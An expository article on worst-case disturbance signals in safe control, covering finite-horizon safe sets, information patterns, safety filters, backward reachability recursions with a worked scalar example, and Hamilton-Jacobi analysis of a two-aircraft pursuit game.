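# Disturbance signals in safe control: worst-case perturbations over a finite horizon

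## Disturbances, horizons and the order of moves

In control engineering, a disturbance signal is a sequence of inputs that act on a system but that its controller does not choose. Examples include gusts of wind on a drone, another driver's steering decisions, and errors in the model used to design the controller. Safe control is the part of the field that deals with keeping a system out of dangerous states despite such inputs. A strict approach is to specify in advance which disturbances may occur, then prove that the controller avoids danger under all of them, including the worst, for a stated length of time.

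The approach belongs to robust control, a branch of control theory that took shape from the late 1970s, when engineers began to include model errors in the design problem. The worst-case problem with bounded disturbances is somewhat older. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, described uncertain quantities only by the sets that contain them, and looked for a controller that succeeds under the worst combination. Some of the recent work comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a control rule by trial and error. Researchers in that field now train such rules against perturbations chosen to make them fail. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), who review both traditions in *The Safety Filter*, say that differences in terminology sometimes lead researchers in one to reinvent old ideas from the other.

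### The system and what can disturb it

Time runs in steps, k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At step k the system has a state x_k, a list of numbers (positions, speeds, joint angles) that suffices to predict its behaviour. The controller picks a control u_k within the limits of the motors, the disturbance takes a value w_k, and the next state follows:

x_(k+1) = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on controllers that learn from data, starts from this equation. The disturbance signal is the whole sequence w_0, ..., w_(N-1). The horizon N is the number of steps for which the designer claims safety, and the failure set F contains the states that the system must never enter, such as a car off the road or a drone on the ground. Some authors work in continuous time, with a differential equation in place of f and a length of time T in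 place of N. The ideas are mostly the same, but Hsu and colleagues warn that a proof about the discrete steps does not cover the moments between them.

The same review lists wind, motor wear and modelling error as examples of w. In a chase, w is the steering of the other vehicle, and Bertsekas and Rhodes already pointed to pursuit games as an application. Model error differs from the other examples because it usually depends on the state. For example, a model that is wrong about friction at high speed is wrong in the same way each time the robot reaches that speed. Designers often ignore this dependence. *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* (2022) describes the standard method, which is to add the unknown function of the state to the random noise and treat the sum as one bounded disturbance. This is sound but pessimistic, because it allows errors that no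 single wrong model could produce.

Without a limit on w, the equation rules out almost nothing. Hsu and colleagues note that for any recorded history, some f and some range of disturbances will reproduce it. In the extreme case, the "model" is that the next state equals the disturbance, which may be anything. A pointwise bound restricts w_k at each step to a disturbance set W, but allows the disturbance to stay at the edge of W indefinitely. A disturbance budget restricts the total over the horizon. This total can be the summed effort, as in *LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026), or the number of deviations along a run, as in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017).

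### Every signal, or most of them

A policy is a rule that chooses the control from what the controller has observed so far. The worst-case safety claim for a starting state x_0 then reads:

there is a policy such that, for every disturbance signal with all its values in W, and for every k from 0 to N, x_k lies outside F.

The policy comes first in that sentence, so the same policy has to work for all the signals. The states for which the claim is true make up the N-step safe set, which is normally smaller than the set of states outside F. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a drone flying at a wall too fast to turn has not yet hit anything but can no longer avoid a crash.

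A safety claim for N steps does not cover step N+1. Hsu and colleagues therefore prefer to require safety for all time, because a mission, though finite, usually lasts longer than the robot's planning horizon. A robust control invariant set avoids the need to check infinitely many steps one by one. It is a region in which some policy can keep the state at every step, whatever the allowed disturbance. If the region does not overlap F, it is enough to check that the policy keeps the state inside for one step from every point in the region, since the same check then applies at each later step.

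A probabilistic safety guarantee need not hold for every disturbance signal. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, define a disturbance signal as one sample path of a random process, and call a system k-step safe if it stays in the safe region through step k with probability at least 1 − ε. The distribution is unknown, and the designer has only a finite number of recorded disturbances. The guarantee is therefore that, with confidence at least 1 − δ over the draw of the recordings, a system that passes the test is k-step safe at level ε. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) poses the same problem over an infinite horizon. A limit on the expected total of violations is weaker still, and Schoellig and colleagues describe such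 limits as common in reinforcement learning.

Wu and colleagues argue for covering less than every disturbance signal because worst-case conditions can be so demanding that the search for a certificate fails or returns one too cautious to be useful. On the other side, Hsu and colleagues argue that the events that matter most for safety are often unlikely because they are extreme, so a probabilistic assessment can miss them. They would accept a probabilistic guarantee for a robot vacuum cleaner but are wary of one for a car. Their concern seems reasonable, but the worst-case guarantee is conditional too. It no longer holds once a gust exceeds the assumed bound, and engineers must use their judgement to choose that bound because no theorem supplies it.

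### A plan fixed in advance

A system with a single number for its state is enough to show most of what follows:

x_(k+1) = 2x_k + u_k + w_k, where the state must satisfy |x| ≤ 10, the control is limited to |u| ≤ 4, and the disturbance to |w| ≤ b.

Without control or disturbance, the state doubles at every step. The failure set is all states above 10 or below −10.

Let b = 1 and x_0 = 0. Suppose the controller chooses all its controls u_0, u_1, u_2, ... at the start and never looks at the state again. The natural choice is all zeros. The first disturbance moves the state by up to 1. Each later step doubles the existing error and adds up to 1 more, so the error can reach 3, then 7, then 15, and 2^k − 1 after k steps. An error of 7 is within the limit but 15 is not, so the plan is guaranteed to be safe for only three steps.

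No other list of planned controls would guarantee that the state stays within the permitted range. Planned controls shift the centre of the range of possible states but don't change its width, which is 30 after four steps, while the permitted range is only 20 wide. This result doesn't depend on the limit on u, so stronger motors would not help.

If the control can depend on the state, the policy u_k = −2x_k cancels the doubling and leaves x_(k+1) = w_k. From the same start, the state stays between −1 and 1 and the control never exceeds 2 in size, for any number of steps. This is why the safety claim begins with "there is a policy". Designers of predictive controllers, which plan several steps ahead and then replan, met the same difficulty. *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* searches over feedback policies instead of fixed input sequences, citing feasibility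 and stability problems, and enforces the constraints for every N-step sequence of disturbances. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that predictions are more realistic when they include future feedback. A planner that ignores its own later corrections must allow for errors that those corrections would remove.

The fixed plan fails the worst-case claim at N = 4, but whether it passes a probabilistic one depends on how the disturbances are distributed. After four steps of zero control the state is 8w_0 + 4w_1 + 2w_2 + w_3. If the disturbances are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the probability that the state exceeds 10 in size is 543/12,288, or about 4.4 per cent, so the plan passes a probabilistic claim with ε = 0.05. If each disturbance is instead −1 or +1 on the toss of a fair coin, the bound on the disturbances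 is the same, but the probability of failure is 6/16, or 37.5 per cent.

### Who moves first

The information pattern specifies what each input may depend on. Writers on the subject tend to keep the quantifiers in order by describing the disturbance as a player who observes and reacts, though a real disturbance such as wind does neither. Bertsekas and Rhodes called this player Nature and laid out the problem as 2N + 1 alternating moves. Nature picks the starting state, the controller picks u_0, Nature picks w_0, and so on through w_(N-1), with each move made in full knowledge of the earlier ones.

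Under this pattern, the control depends on the current state and time, and the disturbance may also depend on the current control. *RAnGE* (2024), a paper on reachability analysis, describes this as an instantaneous information advantage, in which the disturbance can respond immediately to the current control but cannot anticipate later ones. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) write this as a maximum over u followed by a minimum over w at each step.

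This advantage doesn't change a worst-case claim about a deterministic policy, because once the policy is fixed, "every disturbance signal" already includes any reply that a well-informed opponent could make. Letting the control depend on w_k, so that the disturbance moves first, does make a difference. The table gives the largest |x| that the disturbance can force at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the running example, starting from x_0 = 0 and against the best control that each pattern allows.

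| The control may depend on | b = 1 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing after the start (a fixed plan) | 1, 3, 7, 15 | 3, 9, 21, 45 |
| the current state | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 5, 9, 17 |
| the current state and the current disturbance | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

At b = 3, the controller with state feedback can respond to each gust only after the gust has changed the state. It cannot prevent x_1 = 3, and from there even full control gives 2 × 3 − 4 + 3 = 5, then 9, then 17. If it could measure each gust before acting, it would cancel the gust and keep the state at zero.

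Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, define disturbance strategies to exclude the remaining case, a disturbance that depends on future controls. A strategy maps whole control signals to whole disturbance signals and must be non-anticipative: if two control signals agree up to time t, the disturbances it assigns to them must also agree up to time t. Without this requirement, the problem reduces to the first row of the table, where a fixed plan faces a disturbance chosen with knowledge of all its controls.

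Papers do not always make clear which information pattern they assume. *Dominance Regions of Pursuit-evasion Games in Non-anticipative Information Patterns* (2025) has to infer from the whole of an earlier article that the pursuer there may know the evader's future behaviour. It adopts the non-anticipative pattern for its own results. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, defines the unsafe states as those for which there is a disturbance such that every control leads to failure. Read literally, this definition fixes the disturbance before the control, so the control can be chosen in response to it, as in the last row of the table. The intended order appears only in the value function he defines a few lines later, which uses non-anticipative strategies.

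All of this assumes that the controller can measure the state. Often it has only a noisy output, and the policy must then work from the set of states consistent with the readings so far. The theory is weaker in this case. Bertsekas and Rhodes gave necessary and sufficient conditions for exact measurement, but only sufficient conditions for noisy output.

### Safety filters

A robot that never moves is safe but useless. Engineers therefore often leave the task to one controller, which may be a neural network with no guarantees, and put a safety filter between it and the motors. The filter monitors each proposed control and overrides it when safety could otherwise be lost. Hsu and colleagues show that with a perfect filter, one that blocks only those controls that could take the state out of the largest safe set, a designer can optimise the task controller without regard for safety and still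 reach the best performance that safety permits.

One common type of filter switches between the task control and a fallback policy. Let V(x) be the safety value function, the smallest margin to failure along the trajectory from x when the controller maximises this margin and the disturbance minimises it. V is non-negative exactly where safety is still possible. The filter applies the task control if V stays non-negative at the next state for every w in W, and otherwise applies a fallback policy that keeps V from falling below zero. Where V takes too much computation, a simulation can replace it. Model predictive shielding, one of three methods compared in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), simulates one interval of the task control followed by a known backup manoeuvre. It accepts the control if the manoeuvre ends in a region where the system can stay safe. When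 a check fails, the filter uses the manoeuvre from the last check that passed.

Switching produces chatter when the task controller keeps pushing towards the boundary, because the fallback repeatedly cuts in and out. Kim and colleagues add that a filter that tests safety using the backup manoeuvre may interrupt a task controller that would have stayed safe anyway. Borquez shows that a monitor that checks only the current state can act too late, because the system may move from a state where V is positive to one where it is negative between two updates. He computes the set of states from which the system could reach the unsafe region within one interval, and switches at the edge of that larger set. He assumes the worst case for both the control and the disturbance during this interval, because the task controller may not act to keep the system safe.

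The other form makes the smallest correction that will do. It uses a control barrier function h, which is non-negative on a safe set and negative on the failure set, and whose rate of decrease the controller must limit. In the discrete-time version of Oh and colleagues, each state x in the safe set must have a control u for which

h(f(x, u, w)) ≥ β(h(x)) for every w in W,

where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0. With β(r) = r/2, for instance, the margin h may at most halve in one step. The filter then applies the control closest to the proposed one that satisfies the inequality. In continuous time, if the control enters the equations linearly, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve at each update.

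In the running example with b = 1, the barrier filter intervenes earlier and more gently than the switching filter. The controller can keep the state in the interval |x| ≤ 3 for ever, because at the edge the strongest control brings 2 × 3 down to 2 and the disturbance adds at most 1. Take h(x) = 3 − |x| and β(r) = r/2, and suppose that at x = 2 the task controller proposes u = −1. The next state could then reach 4, which is outside the interval. A switching filter whose fallback maximises the worst-case margin applies u = −4. The barrier filter applies u = −2.5, which keeps the next state at or below 2.5, so the margin, which was 1, is still at least 0.5. If the proposal is u = −2, the switching filter leaves it unchanged because the next state cannot exceed 3, but the barrier filter still corrects it to −2.5.

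The two forms can share a certificate. Oh and colleagues prove that the safety value function is a valid barrier function under bounded disturbances, and that it covers the largest possible safe set. On a grid, as Schoellig and colleagues explain, the computation needed to find the value function grows exponentially with the number of state variables, whereas a hand-made barrier function takes less computation but generally certifies a smaller region and is hard to find for nonlinear systems. Either filter also needs things that no certificate provides. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, a corrective action that the motors can deliver, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. In the example, the interval from −3 to 3 came from a line of arithmetic. For most systems, finding a safe set large enough to be useful takes substantial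 computation, usually by working backwards from the failure set one step at a time.

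## Holding a linear system within limits for N steps

Bertsekas and Rhodes solved the worst-case problem by computing sets of states rather than trajectories. In their system, x_(k+1) = f_k(x_k, u_k) + g_k(w_k), the disturbance w_k enters through a separate additive term. They asked whether a controller can bring the state into a target set at the final step, and whether it can keep the state inside a "target tube", a sequence of prescribed sets, one for each step. The N-step safety claim is the tube problem in which the prescribed set at every step contains all states outside the failure set.

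The analysis starts at the last step, which is the easiest because nothing follows it, and works backwards. At each step, the disturbance comes after the control and can depend on it.

### The backward recursion

Let X be the set of permitted states and C_k the k-step safe set. C_0 is X itself. Three operations turn C_k into C_(k+1):

1. Shrink C_k by the disturbance set W, keeping only the points z for which z + w lies in C_k for every w in W.
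2. Find all the states that some permitted control sends into this smaller set.
3. Discard any of them that lie outside X.

The recursion also gives the control policy. With k + 1 steps to go, the controller applies any control that sends the state into the shrunken C_k, so the disturbance cannot then push it out of C_k. Usually a range of controls will work, and the designer can choose the one that uses the least effort or is smoothest.

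Starting in C_N is sufficient, since the policy leads from C_N to C_(N-1) and so on down to C_0. It is also necessary. From a permitted state outside C_(k+1), no control reaches the shrunken set, so for every control at least one allowed disturbance leaves the next state outside C_k. Repeating the argument shows that such disturbances can drive the state out of X within k + 1 steps. Therefore, no policy can guarantee that a state starting outside C_N stays in X for N steps, whatever method the designer uses to find the policy.

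The argument assumes that earlier disturbances don't affect which ones are allowed next. A limit on the total disturbance over all N steps violates this assumption unless the state includes how much of that limit remains.

### The running example

For x_(k+1) = 2x_k + u_k + w_k, with |x| ≤ 10, |u| ≤ 4 and |w| ≤ b, every safe set is an interval |x| ≤ c_k, and the recursion reduces to arithmetic on c_k. Shrinking the interval leaves |z| ≤ c_k − b. A control of up to 4 can bring 2x into that range if |2x| ≤ c_k − b + 4. Hence c_0 = 10 and

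c_(k+1) = min(10, (c_k − b + 4)/2), provided that c_k ≥ b.

If c_k is less than b, the spread of the disturbance is wider than the target and the next set is empty. The table gives the radii for two values of b, then the largest b for which at least one state is safe for k steps. The last column applies to a controller that sees w_k before it chooses u_k.

| Steps k | c_k for b = 1 | c_k for b = 3 | Largest b | Largest b if w_k is visible first |
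|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | no limit | no limit |
| 1 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 4.75 | 3.25 | 4.67 | 7.33 |
| 3 | 3.875 | 2.125 | 3.14 | 5.43 |
| 4 | 3.4375 | empty | 2.53 | 4.67 |
| for ever | 3 | empty | 2 | 4 |

With b = 1, the state x_0 = 5 is inside C_1 but outside C_2. Two disturbances of +1 push it out of the limits within two steps even with full braking, because x_1 is at least 10 − 4 + 1 = 7 and x_2 is at least 14 − 4 + 1 = 11.

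With b = 3, a policy can guarantee three steps from any state within 2.125 of zero, but no policy can guarantee four steps from any state. No single disturbance signal causes this limit. Against a constant +3, for example, a controller starting at zero could apply −3 at every step and stay there. But from zero, any policy whose first control is zero or positive fails by the fourth step under constant +3, and any policy whose first control is negative fails by the fourth step under constant −3.

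### The largest disturbance for each horizon

While the sets are non-empty, the recursion has the solution

c_k = (4 − b) + (6 + b)/2^k.

A safe set for N steps exists as long as c_(N-1) is at least b. Solving this for b gives

b ≤ (6 + 2^(N+1))/(2^N − 1), which is the same as 2 + 8/(2^N − 1).

By symmetry, the best starting state is zero. The disturbance then acts N times, and each action's effect doubles at every later step, so the combined effect is b(2^N − 1). The controller has only N − 1 useful inputs, because the direction of the disturbance is unknown at the first step. Their combined effect is 4(2^(N-1) − 1). The formula follows from requiring that the disturbance's effect minus the controller's not exceed 10.

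If the controller sees each disturbance before acting, its first action can also counter the disturbance, and the bound becomes 4 + 10/(2^N − 1). For b up to 4, the controller can cancel every disturbance indefinitely. If b exceeds 4, a constant disturbance eventually overpowers the control, even if the controller knows the entire signal in advance.

When b is 2 or less, the infinite-horizon safe set is |x| ≤ 4 − b whether or not the controller sees w_k before choosing its input. When b is between 2 and 4, the set is still |x| ≤ 4 − b if the controller sees w_k first, but is empty otherwise. *On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (2021) gives a related result for a class of linear systems with box-shaped limits on the state and no limits on the control. For a system with n state variables, seeing more than n steps ahead adds no states to the safe set, although one further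 step of preview does give the controller more choice of inputs. *Quantifying the Value of Preview Information for Safety Control* (2023) introduces safety regret, which measures how the largest invariant set varies with the length of the preview, and shows how to estimate this regret without computing the set.

Bertsekas and Rhodes had reached the reversed order of moves through pursuit games. In these games, the evader wants to keep the state in an escape tube, and the pursuer wants it to leave at least once. Either player can be certain of winning only if it can win when it moves first at every step and its opponent replies. From some states, neither player can be certain of winning. Zero is such a state in the running example with b = 3 and N = 4, because the controller loses if it has to commit first and wins if the disturbance does. Randomised strategies are the usual next step in game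 theory, but Bertsekas and Rhodes did not pursue them.

### What happens at step N + 1

With b = 1, the edge of C_3 is at 3.875. Starting there, with full braking against a constant disturbance of +1, the state goes to 4.75, then 6.5, then 10, so it stays safe for the three steps certified by C_3. The fourth step takes it to 17, which is outside the limits.

A three-step certificate does not show this, since the recursion only requires the final state to be in X, and a state on the edge of X meets that requirement. The sets C_k are generally not robust control invariant. Rungger and Tabuada (2016) point out in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* that in general no feedback law derived from one of these sets will keep the state within limits forever.

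If two consecutive sets are equal, all later sets are the same, and that set is the largest invariant set. In the running example with b = 1, this never happens because the radii, 3 + 7/2^k, approach 3 but never reach it.

Bertsekas and Rhodes left the infinite horizon to a later publication. Rungger and Tabuada restate the result that Bertsekas then proved: when the sets involved are closed and bounded, the C_k converge to the largest invariant set, so the recursion can approximate it from outside as accurately as desired. Without this condition, the result can fail. Suppose a controller can move the state from 0 to any whole number, after which the state falls by one at each step, and the system fails after reaching 1. By choosing a large enough number, the controller can delay failure for any finite number of steps, but no policy can prevent it forever. Every finite-horizon safe set therefore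 contains 0, but the largest invariant set is empty.

Even when the sets converge, the computation has to stop at some point, and stopping early leaves a set that is slightly too large. To correct for this, Rungger and Tabuada run the recursion with a disturbance set that is larger than the real one by a margin ρ, and stop when one set exceeds the next by no more than ρ. A control that puts the state in the earlier set with ρ to spare also puts it in the later one, so the later set is invariant under the real disturbance. With b = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the radii in the running example are 10, 6.25, 4.375, 3.4375 and 2.96875. The last two differ by less than 0.5, so the recursion stops after four steps, with an invariant interval about 1 per cent shorter than the longest possible one.

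One can also start from a small invariant set and enlarge it. Liu and Ozay (2022) call this the inside-out algorithm in *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets*. Every set it produces is invariant, so the user can stop at any time. For b = 1, the interval |x| ≤ 1 is invariant, and the same recursion increases its radius to 2, 2.5, 2.75 and so on towards 3, halving the remaining gap each time. Liu and Ozay prove that this exponential convergence holds for linear systems with convex, closed and bounded limits whenever some later set contains the first one in its interior.

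Without that condition, the algorithm can get stuck. Their scalar example is the system x_(k+1) = 0.5x_k + u_k + w_k with |x| ≤ 10, |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 2, for which the whole set |x| ≤ 10 is invariant. If the algorithm starts from |x| ≤ 3, the radius grows to 4, 6 and then 10, so it finds the whole set in three steps. If it starts from |x| ≤ 2, which is also invariant, the radius stays at 2.

*Safety Control of Positive Monotone Systems with Bounded Uncertainties* (Sadraddini and Belta, 2016) studies road networks in which more cars now, or more arrivals, never mean fewer cars later. The largest disturbance is therefore always the worst, so simulating that one signal is enough to decide safety. If a finite sequence of traffic-light settings brings every queue back to its starting length or below under the heaviest arrivals, then repeating that sequence is safe forever, without measuring the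 queues. In the running example, more disturbance also means a larger x, but fixed plans fail because the state has limits on both sides. A plan that counteracts the largest disturbance pushes the state into the opposite limit when the disturbance is small.

### More than one state variable

With several state variables, the intervals become regions with flat faces (polyhedra) if X and the control limits have flat faces. Shrinking such a region by W is easy. Each face has a direction z at right angles to it, and the face moves inwards by the support function of W,

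h_W(z) = the largest value of z·w over all w in W,

which measures how far the disturbance reaches in that direction. Only the extremes of W matter here. Bertsekas and Rhodes note that for convex targets, filling in the gaps in W changes nothing. A disturbance that is always exactly −1 or +1 gives the same safe sets as one that may take any value in between.

Finding the states that some control sends into the shrunken region is harder, and the number of faces tends to increase as the recursion goes back in time. Bertsekas and Rhodes expected this increase to strain the controller's memory. Rungger and Tabuada state that when the sets are unions of polyhedra, the computation needed for the set operations grows exponentially with the number of steps in the worst case.

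In their 1971 paper, Bertsekas and Rhodes avoid this problem by replacing each set with an ellipsoid that fits inside it. A single matrix describes each ellipsoid, however long the horizon is, and the resulting policy is linear in the state. But every replacement discards some safe states, so the condition is only sufficient, and the calculation can fail to find a policy when one exists. Bertsekas and Rhodes acknowledged that they had no precise estimate of how much the approximation loses.

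They treated noisy measurements similarly. The controller maintains an ellipsoid that is certain to contain the true state, steers its centre, and shrinks the target by the ellipsoid's size. This again excludes some safe states, because it allows the estimation error to take any value in the ellipsoid at every step, although the real error depends on past disturbances.

Fixing the feedback law in advance makes the exact calculation much easier, since there is no longer a control to search for, but the result covers only that law. *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances* (2026) uses the recursion in this form, tightening each constraint by the support function of the disturbance set. The recursion ends after finitely many steps if the feedback law makes the system stable, the limits are bounded, and the origin remains strictly inside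 them after the accumulated tightening.

### Disturbances too large for any policy

The critical value b = 2 in the running example came from solving the recursion by hand. In *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025) derive comparable formulas for linear systems x_(k+1) = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k of any dimension. They fix the shape of the disturbance set, scale it by a factor α, and look for values of α at which no policy can keep the state in X forever.

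Their method amounts to looking at the system along one well-chosen direction. Let φ be a left eigenvector of A with a real eigenvalue λ, which means that φ·(Ax) = λ(φ·x) for every x. The number ξ = φ·x then follows

ξ_(k+1) = λξ_k + φ·(Bu_k) + φ·w_k.

This is the running example again with different constants. The support functions of the three sets in the direction φ give the limits on the state, the control and the disturbance. Write these as h_X, h_U and h_W, with h_W measured before scaling. If no policy can hold ξ within its limits, none can hold x. For λ > 0 and sets that are symmetric about zero, k steps are impossible if

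α h_W (1 + λ + ... + λ^(k-1)) > h_X + h_U (1 + λ + ... + λ^(k-2)).

The control sum is one term shorter than the disturbance sum, for the reason given earlier. Substituting λ = 2, h_X = 10, h_U = 4 and h_W = 1 gives the critical bounds in the table.

Letting k grow shows that if λ is at least 1 and λh_X exceeds h_U, no policy works forever once α exceeds h_U/(λh_W). This threshold doesn't depend on the limits on the state, so for an unstable system, widening them only delays failure, and not by much. In the running example with b = 2.1, raising the limit from 10 to 1,000 increases the number of steps a controller can guarantee from 6 to 13. A designer who wants safety forever needs a stronger motor, whose push in the direction φ is at least λ times that of the disturbance.

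If λ is below 1, the threshold is ((1 − λ)h_X + h_U)/h_W, and wider limits help because the system's own tendency to return to zero offsets part of the disturbance. Negative eigenvalues make the state jump from side to side, and complex ones make the relevant direction rotate. The formulas for these eigenvalues are longer, but Trodden and colleagues find the same division between stable and unstable cases.

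One motivation is security, where w is false data that an attacker injects into the control signal. The formula shows that an attacker can push an unstable system outside its limits without cancelling every control, which would require a disturbance as strong as the motor and knowledge of what the motor is about to do. In the running example, any disturbance stronger than 2 is enough against a motor of strength 4. The attacker only has to push at full strength in whichever direction ξ already points.

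One numerical example in the paper has two state variables, with |x_1| ≤ 5 and |x_2| ≤ 2, a control between −0.5 and 1, and a disturbance of up to α in each variable. The eigenvalues are 1.2 and −1.5. Calculating from the paper's support functions gives thresholds of α = 0.29 for the eigenvalue 1.2 and α = 0.53 for −1.5. The slower instability is more dangerous here because the control has less than half as much effect in its direction.

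The true limit is lower still. The control in this example is twice as strong in one direction as in the other, and the theorem tests each direction separately and takes the larger result. Applying the interval recursion directly to ξ, which allows the controller to hold the state off-centre, shows that no policy can keep the system safe forever when α is above about 0.21. The theorem's condition does not hold until α reaches 0.29.

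Looking along one direction at a time is a more basic source of slack, because a single motor may have to serve several directions at once. Consider two variables with a shared control:

x_(k+1) = 2x_k + u_k + w_k and y_(k+1) = 2.1y_k + u_k + v_k, where |x| and |y| may not exceed 10, |u| may not exceed 4, and w and v may each take any value up to b in size.

Taken separately, the two directions give thresholds of 2 and 1.90. But the control cancels in the difference d = x − y, which follows d_(k+1) = 2d_k − 0.1y_k + w_k − v_k. The term 0.1y never exceeds 1 in magnitude, while w − v can reach 2b with either sign, so for any b above 0.5 the disturbance can make d grow without limit, whatever the controller does.

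The paper's derivation introduces slack by replacing the exact recursion with a simpler sequence of sets. The exact recursion intersects with X at every step before adding the effect of the control. The simpler sequence postpones the intersections, which makes the sets larger, so they can remain non-empty even when the true safe set is empty. Trodden and colleagues report that their bounds are tight in some numerical cases and conservative in others. They leave for future work the converse, a formula for how small a disturbance must be to guarantee that a policy exists.

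## Two aircraft on a collision course

The earlier sets kept flat faces because the equations were linear. The equations of a turning aircraft contain sines, cosines and products, so the safe states can form almost any shape. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, therefore computed a function whose sign separates safe states from unsafe ones. In their main example, two aircraft fly at the same altitude. The designer controls the evader, and the disturbance signal is the turning of the other aircraft, the pursuer. The certificate has to hold even if the pursuer's pilot is trying to collide.

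### The game

Each aircraft flies at a constant speed v and can turn left or right at any rate up to ω. It takes six numbers to describe the pair, but a collision depends only on where the pursuer is relative to the evader. Placing the evader at the origin leaves three: the pursuer's distance ahead x_1, its distance to the left x_2, and its relative heading x_3. With u as the evader's turn rate and w as the pursuer's, Mitchell (2020), in *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution*, gives the equations of motion, which for equal speeds are

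dx_1/dt = −v + v cos x_3 + u x_2
dx_2/dt = v sin x_3 − u x_1
dx_3/dt = w − u

The terms u x_2 and −u x_1 appear because the axes turn with the evader. When the evader turns left, everything around it swings to the right in these axes.

The failure set contains every state in which the aircraft are within a distance r of each other. Since the heading doesn't matter, this set is a cylinder in the three-dimensional state space. For air traffic, r is five nautical miles, the horizontal separation required by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The margin to failure is

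ℓ(x) = √(x_1² + x_2²) − r.

### From a short time step to an equation

Let V(x, τ) be the safety value function with time τ left: the smallest margin from now until the end, when the evader maximises it and the pursuer minimises it. With no time left, V(x, 0) = ℓ(x). For longer times, consider a short interval δ. The worst moment is either now or later, so, apart from errors that vanish as δ shrinks,

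V(x, τ) = min{ ℓ(x), max_u min_w V(x + δ f(x, u, w), τ − δ) },

where f is the right-hand side of the equations of motion. This is the backward recursion of the linear case, applied to a function instead of a set.

If V is smooth, its value after the interval is about V + δ(∇V·f − ∂V/∂τ), where the gradient ∇V lists how fast V changes with each state variable. Subtracting V from both sides and letting δ go to zero gives

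min{ ℓ(x) − V, max_u min_w ∇V·f(x, u, w) − ∂V/∂τ } = 0.

This is a Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, named partly after Rufus Isaacs, who developed the theory of pursuit games in the early 1950s. At each state, at least one of the two terms is zero. If the first is zero, the worst moment is the current one. If the second is zero, V changes with the horizon at the rate set by the players' best moves.

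The max-min term is called the Hamiltonian, H. Writing p for ∇V, it comes to

H = v p_1(cos x_3 − 1) + v p_2 sin x_3 + ω|p_1 x_2 − p_2 x_1 − p_3| − ω|p_3|.

Suppose V still equals the margin ℓ. If the pursuer is straight ahead and flying towards the evader, then p = (1, 0, 0), x_3 = 180° and H = −2v, the rate at which the gap closes. If the pursuer is straight behind on the same heading, H = 0, because the pursuer can't catch an aircraft of equal speed. This is why the unsafe region extends many miles in front of an aircraft but not far behind it.

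The formula also gives both policies. The evader turns at full rate in the direction given by the sign of p_1 x_2 − p_2 x_1 − p_3, and the pursuer turns at full rate in the direction opposite to the sign of p_3.

V has a kink at states where escaping left and escaping right are equally good, so its gradient doesn't exist there. Mathematicians therefore use viscosity solutions, a weaker kind of solution that is still unique. Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games*, use them in a proof for the related problem of reaching a target while avoiding obstacles, and apply the result to two aircraft in wind.

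### The worst moment, not the last

Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other from 20 nautical miles apart, each covering 8 miles a minute. They meet after 75 seconds. After 150 seconds they are 20 miles apart again, and the margin is back to 15 miles. A value function that measured only the final margin would classify this flight as safe.

Solving the final-moment problem for every horizon and then taking the smallest value doesn't fix this in general. The evader may be able to avoid a collision at any one moment, yet have no single manoeuvre that avoids a collision at every moment. An earlier method by Mitchell and Tomlin took the minimum this way, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is unsound for some nonconvex problems.

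Their 2005 solution gives the pursuer a second input, s, between 0 and 1, that multiplies the equations of motion: dx/dt = s f(x, u, w). Setting s = 0 freezes both aircraft. If the pursuer can bring the state into the cylinder at any moment, it can freeze the game there, so the collision still counts at the end. Freezing can't create a collision that wouldn't otherwise happen, because the frozen trajectory passes only through states that the original one also visits. This turns the worst margin in the real game into a final margin in the modified one, which existing theory could handle.

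In the equation, the extra input has a simple effect. The pursuer chooses s to make sH as small as possible, which means s = 1 when H is negative and s = 0 when it is positive. Hence

∂V/∂τ = min{0, H(x, ∇V)}.

V never increases as the horizon gets longer. For a fixed failure set, this equation has the same solution as the one derived above. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (Fisac, Chen and colleagues, 2014) shows that the version containing ℓ explicitly also works when the failure set moves, without adding time as a state variable.

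The published proof had a circular step in one of its lemmas. In a footnote fifteen years later, Mitchell credits Andre Platzer with spotting it. The version in Mitchell's 2002 thesis avoids the problem by making a slightly weaker claim, with a strict inequality.

### What the pursuer may know

The pursuer in this game uses a non-anticipative strategy, which means its turn rate may depend on the evader's past and present turn rates but not on later ones. Mitchell and colleagues chose this by ruling out the alternatives. If both players committed to complete plans at the start, the result would not apply to aircraft whose controllers respond to measurements. If the pursuer knew the evader's future turns, it would have information nobody has. The most natural assumption is that both players know only the current state, but this is hard to turn into a differential equation.

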